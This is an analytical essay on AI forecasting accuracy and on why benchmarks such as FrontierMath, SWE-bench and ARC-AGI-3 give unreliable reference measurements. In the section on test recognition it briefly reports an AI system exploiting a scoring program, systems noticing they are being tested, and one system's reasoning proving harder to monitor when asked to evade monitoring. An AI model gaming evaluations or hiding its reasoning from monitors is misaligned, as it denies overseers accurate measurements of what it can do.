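A survey of 421 people gives a broader picture of how forecasts for 2025 turned out. The AI Digest, which ran it, recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually optimistic group about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column, added here, gives the actual change as a share of the change they forecast:

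| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
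| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks overall but badly on the two questions about AI's place in the world, where they erred in opposite directions. They underestimated revenue partly because they started from an outdated figure. The three companies already had about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI notes that many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. One participant reviewed their own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that they, too, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. They called this the reverse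 of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness.

Doubling everyone's revenue forecasts would have made some of them less accurate, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that annualised AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, written a few months before that date, called this his clearest miss and gave $60 billion as the best figure.

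Panels with more formal credentials have not clearly done better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels that compare subject experts with superforecasters, people who have done very well in earlier forecasting contests. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) covers one such contest and concludes, "They were all wrong." Epoch AI mentions another study, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. The survey's respondents made the same mistake. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which their median forecast had given a 30% chance.

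A forecaster learns more from measuring how far off past predictions were than from counting how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals show that its predictions often fail, but not whether they are usually too early or too late, which a forecaster would need to know to correct them.

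### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Checking a forecast's inputs can be more useful than checking its conclusion. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate when companies could afford enough computing power to train an AI system as capable as a person. Its central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that estimate now looks too late.

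Cotra's forecast depends on effective compute, the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her inputs implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year. A later review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, put the growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithmic progress to add 30% a year and it added about 200%. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

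An error in a growth rate has a large effect over a long forecast. Astral Codex Ten gives the scale of the problem as 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would take under 12. Cotra's choice of biological comparisons mattered little compared with the growth rate, although early critics had concentrated on it.

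Cotra made the error worse by trying to correct for a bias. Her main source was a measurement of how much less computation later AI systems needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 70% a year. She suspected that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tasks than on general ability, so she lowered the estimate. Later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The measurement was therefore a poor match for the progress on general ability she needed to estimate, and she adjusted it in the wrong direction. She had also said that she had studied this input less than any other.

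When Crox put the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's forecast model, its central date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes this as encouraging for forecasting, because the corrected date matches what many people now expect. But agreement with current expectations does not confirm the date. The retrospective shows that one input was badly wrong, while the rest of the forecast, including how much computation human-level AI requires, has not yet been tested.

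### Adjusting today's forecasts by past errors

The AI Futures Project proposes writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, measuring how fast reality is moving along it, and speeding up or slowing down the rest of the forecast accordingly. We can try a version of this on the survey's past data. For each of the five benchmarks, we multiply the forecast change by the average ratio of actual to forecast change on the other four. For SWE-bench Verified, this raises the forecast gain by 30%, although it was already much too high. The correction also worsens the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, leaves Cybench almost unchanged and improves only OSWorld.

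Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so even the recorded outcomes are not entirely certain. Some respondents also answered before the survey listed the results of OpenAI's o3, which had already raised several of the starting scores.

These forecasts also provide fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. All 421 people answered the same 11 questions about the same year, and many of the same AI systems determined the results. Asking more people the same questions would not add independent tests. If half the error variance is shared, as in the earlier example of the indices, the 15 predictions in the grading of *AI 2027* are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones.

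With so few independent cases, correcting forecasts for past bias can easily make them less accurate. Subtracting an estimated bias replaces the true bias with the error of the estimate, so it helps only if the true bias is larger than that error. With 1.9 independent cases, the error is about 0.73 times the typical miss, compared with about 0.26 times if all 15 cases were independent.

Accurate forecasts over one year are also weak evidence of who will be right about the next ten. Respondents who expected machines to match people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores but interpret them so differently that their timelines differ by decades.

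Forecasters may also have made the correction already. After publishing *AI 2027*, its authors moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches that level when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026, his date was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

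If someone had then divided the remaining 15 months by the 65% pace from February's grading, the date would have moved eight months later, to July 2028, because of an error that Kokotajlo already knew about. By then the group had also regraded the scenario and put its pace at 70 to 90%. Other forecasters have reversed direction in similar ways. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved towards later dates because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Its later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved towards faster progress. It estimated that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from the factor of about four that its author had expected.

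### How modellers have answered the call for validation

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found that their forecast model had failed an important test. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) takes this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that. The closely related category of software uplift had received the worst grade in February, so a correction based on that grade would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

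METR's figure is still an estimate, and a weaker test of forecasts than a published test score would be. METR considers an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold plausible. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a speed-up of between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, names the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt among those surprised, because he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold. Greenblatt's forecast would have been right at the low end of METR's range. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its benchmark index could exaggerate the real improvement and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

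The AI Futures Project has responded to such problems partly by changing its inputs. In August, Lifland and colleagues called time horizons a weak basis for predicting when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows which horizon it would correspond to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of their forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

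Much of the evidence for the growth in uplift comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably overestimate their own speed, but argue that the trend holds unless this bias has been growing considerably. Their argument assumes a stationary bias, which nobody has tested for these surveys. They also found it somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of input, but it didn't prevent the November surprise.

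Lifland and colleagues' other response was to fit the forecast model to the new result. The model simulates many possible trajectories, and they kept only those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The central date for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, then became February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. This is a sensible way to use new data, but it can't validate the model, because they chose the trajectories to match the November estimate. They also looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

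In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that many forecasters were only making changes they should have made months earlier, when the companies were already reporting rapid progress. He also thinks some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. *AI 2027* describes that outcome as likely if nobody deliberately slows development.

An earlier test was due at the end of 2026. In the forecast model published with the scenario, a central trajectory reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. The AI Futures Project says that a trajectory fitted to the same scenario in its newer model reaches about a year. The two differ by a factor of more than 15, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its measurements can't show which forecast is closer.

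## Why independent reference measurements of AI are scarce

METR's lack of tasks longer than 30 hours is part of a wider shortage of independent reference measurements. A test can check a trend over several years only if it stays informative that long. The test also needs a correct answer key, developers must not have trained on it, and someone other than the developers should control it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, has had trouble with each of these four requirements.

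### How quickly tests saturate

The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of research problems that can take experts weeks. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score in July 2025 at 6.3%. Fourteen months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's new AI system of that name scored 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its newsletters and OpenAI's announcement give these scores:

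| AI system | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

A test can rank AI systems only while their scores are well above the minimum and well below the maximum. In July 2025 Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero on Tier 4, so it couldn't rank them. By September 2026 the best system had solved all but one of its problems. Tier 4 was useful for little more than a year, while METR's series covers about seven years.

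Other tests become too easy about as quickly. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Measuring a long trend therefore requires linking several tests, as in the ECI.

### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven.

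Wrong answer keys lower a strong AI system's score more than a weak one's, because the weak system would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway. Suppose 38% of the problems are faulty, as in Tier 4, and every correct solution to them is marked wrong. A system that can solve a tenth of all the problems then scores about 6%, a loss of 4 points, while a system that can solve all of them scores 62%, a loss of 38 points. The bias grows as AI improves, so progress looks slower than it is.

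Correcting the test can make progress look faster. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems on the original Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and it got credit for none of them, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. Nearly half of the rise from 38% to 88% in the table could therefore come from the new answer key. The real share is probably smaller, since correct work on a faulty problem isn't always marked wrong. On one misstated public problem, several AI systems gave the right answer to the question as written.

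The same flattening probably affected SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its system o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, mostly tests that require details missing from the task description. One test fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions.

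That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a system that worked only from the task descriptions would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, much more slowly than before. A forecaster could easily have mistaken this slower rise for a slowdown in AI progress, but the faulty problems may have caused much of it.

The audit examined problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to miss tests that accept bad solutions. OpenAI looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers found 249. By those counts, 66 to 73% of the tasks are sound. The best AI system passed 80.3%, so at least 8 to 14 percentage points of its score must have come from broken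 tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

The true share of broken tasks may be even higher, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Epoch AI and OpenAI both used AI systems to find suspicious problems, which makes a large audit affordable. Using AI also makes the corrected test a little less independent, because any error that both the auditing system and the tested system fail to detect will remain in the test.

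### Exposure in training

SWE-bench Verified has a second bias that works in the opposite direction. Its problems come from public software projects, and developers train AI systems on public code. To find out how much the systems remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini recited details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

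GPT-5 knew the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another AI system check the strongest cases for leaks. Showing that a model recalls some problems also doesn't show how much this raises its score. The closest thing to an estimate comes from 31 problems, about 6% of the benchmark, that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible without inside knowledge. However, GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing requirements.

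Faulty tests lower the scores of strong systems, and scores rise as more of the benchmark gets into training data. Nobody has measured both effects over time on SWE-bench Verified, so we can't say whether its score trend is too steep or too flat.

New problems can reveal weaknesses that a test misses when AI systems have already seen its problems. On ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills that uses known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the systems had seen these flaws before, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Part of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. To separate this effect from that of prior exposure, OpenAI would have needed to give both versions to a system that had seen neither set of flaws.

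A search for memorised answers also can't detect training on similar tasks. Developers are more tempted to train this way once release announcements routinely include a benchmark's scores, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Dependence on the harness

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and goals by exploring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

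The standard harness lets an AI system carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the system can reuse earlier work. These changes affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

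In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tripling started from Sol's standard score of 7.8%, the comparison looks like this:

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Growth | 8-fold | about 4-fold |

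Much of the press, including TNW in its first report, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two columns and gives nearly 13-fold growth. Comparing scores within either column is fair. The standard harness is the same for all developers, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use the product. But a forecaster who switches from one to the other partway through a series will record a jump that no change in the AI systems caused.

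The FrontierMath results also contain less visible changes of this kind. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the number of tokens an AI system may use tenfold, because newer systems kept hitting the limit, and reran only some recent ones. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its own harness timed out. Network errors interrupted eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts at Tier 4, and Epoch AI's procedure generally counted such attempts as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, but without those errors it could have scored up to 19%, three times the record at the time.

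### Recognition of tests

Unlike a weather balloon's thermometer, an AI system can sometimes tell that it is being tested. While working on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "hidden tests will check new behavior", which is easy to guess from the format of such problems. Recognizing a test biases the result only if the system then behaves differently than it would for a customer. It might exploit the scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks, or take more care than it would in ordinary use.

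Evaluators can look for signs that an AI system recognized a test by reading its written reasoning, but this may become less informative. In tests that explicitly asked the systems to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the system didn't notice one, and nobody can yet measure the resulting bias.

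### Ownership and access

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any AI system on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

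At that announcement, OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% for o3, while other AI systems scored less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained publicly and that the organisation's associate director apologised. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but told critics that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

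Such a test is now possible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI holds: all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. OpenAI's systems scored as follows:

| AI system and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
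| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

The results show no consistent sign that OpenAI benefited from its access, but the check is not very sensitive. With only 53 solutions held back in Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin on the difference is about 15 points, so a real advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The two Tier 4 results, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports for GPT-5.2 Pro, suggest that the problems held back in that tier may be easier, which could hide an advantage. Epoch AI could allow for this by comparing the gaps with those of another company's AI systems.

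Companies other than OpenAI also pay for outside measurements. Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' work on joining benchmarks, and two of the five researchers work there. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the 2% score, which is good evidence that it kept its independence. But developers can still influence which measurements are made if evaluators depend on them for money and early access.

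Giving outside evaluators access doesn't guarantee a reference that others can use. Anthropic's redactions, for example, prevent other forecasters from using much of the evidence behind METR's October 2026 assessment to correct a trend.

### The cost of human times

Human working times avoid many of these problems, but they become more expensive as AI improves. Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of a given length, with four successful attempts at each, and paid $150 an hour, its rate in the first trial with software developers:

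| Length of each task | Hours of skilled work | Pay | Growth in AI time horizons during one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 960 | $144,000 | about 1% |
| One month (167 hours) | 20,000 | $3 million | 11% to 27% |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 240,000 | $36 million | 3.4-fold to 17-fold |

The last column uses METR's doubling times of 207 and 89 days. More funding can pay for more attempts in parallel, but it can't make a year-long task finish sooner. The table leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

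ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's standard run and $19,000 on the adapted one. For tasks of a month or more, paying people to do the work would cost far more than running the AI system.

### What would help

Private tests reduce exposure, and OpenAI now recommends that experts write new problems that are never made public. FrontierMath was largely private, but 42% of its problems still had errors. Privacy may have delayed the discovery of these errors, since fewer people could check the answers. Private problems also reach a developer's servers whenever its AI system takes the test there. To avoid this, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers, but those servers failed so often that Epoch AI scored only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3.

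Problems that nobody has solved are safer still, because there is no solution to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI system gets $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two problems (3%). This design removes most doubts about exposure and grading, provided the Lean version of each conjecture is accurate. But there is no human solving time for an unsolved problem, so the results can't be used to check a time horizon.

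**Rerunning old AI systems on new tests** addresses saturation by putting old and new scores on one scale. It works only with systems that get useful scores on both tests. Rerunning the three systems that scored zero on Tier 4 would show that it was too hard for them, but not by how much. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few AI systems have done well on them yet. Evaluators therefore need to link the two tests while the old one still separates the best systems and the new one has begun to.

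Epoch AI had such an overlap when it corrected FrontierMath. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that the rankings stayed similar while scores rose across the board. Rerunning the systems in one harness would also remove jumps caused by software changes, if developers keep the old systems available. Rerunning them can't remove exposure, which would still distort the link between the two tests.

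Timing tasks before AI systems attempt them prevents evaluators from adjusting the human times once they know which tasks AI can do, but it doesn't reduce the cost of timing. Evaluators could spend less by timing a random sample of the long tasks and using the results to correct expert estimates for the rest, as in prediction-powered inference. METR's figures for the errors in expert estimates and single attempts imply that timing ten tasks with four attempts each would reveal the experts' average bias to within a factor of about two. For month-long tasks, this would take 6,680 hours and cost about $1 million. An error of a factor of two would still shift a forecast by one doubling time, which is three to seven months.

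Forecasts registered in advance would supply the resolved forecasts that, according to Sarma and colleagues, the field lacks. They also prevent forecasters from deciding afterwards which version of a prediction counts. But they don't make the test used to resolve them more reliable. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a play-money market about the record at the end of 2025, at one point gave a 50% chance to a score between 10 and 20% and a 28% chance to one between 20 and 30%. The record before GPT-5.2 Pro was 19%, or nine of 48 problems, and a tenth correct answer would have moved it into the higher range. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and changed several AI systems' scores.

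A useful registered forecast would therefore specify the test version, the harness, the budget, and how cheating and network failures are handled. A forecast that some AI system would score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 would have been right under one harness but wrong under the other.
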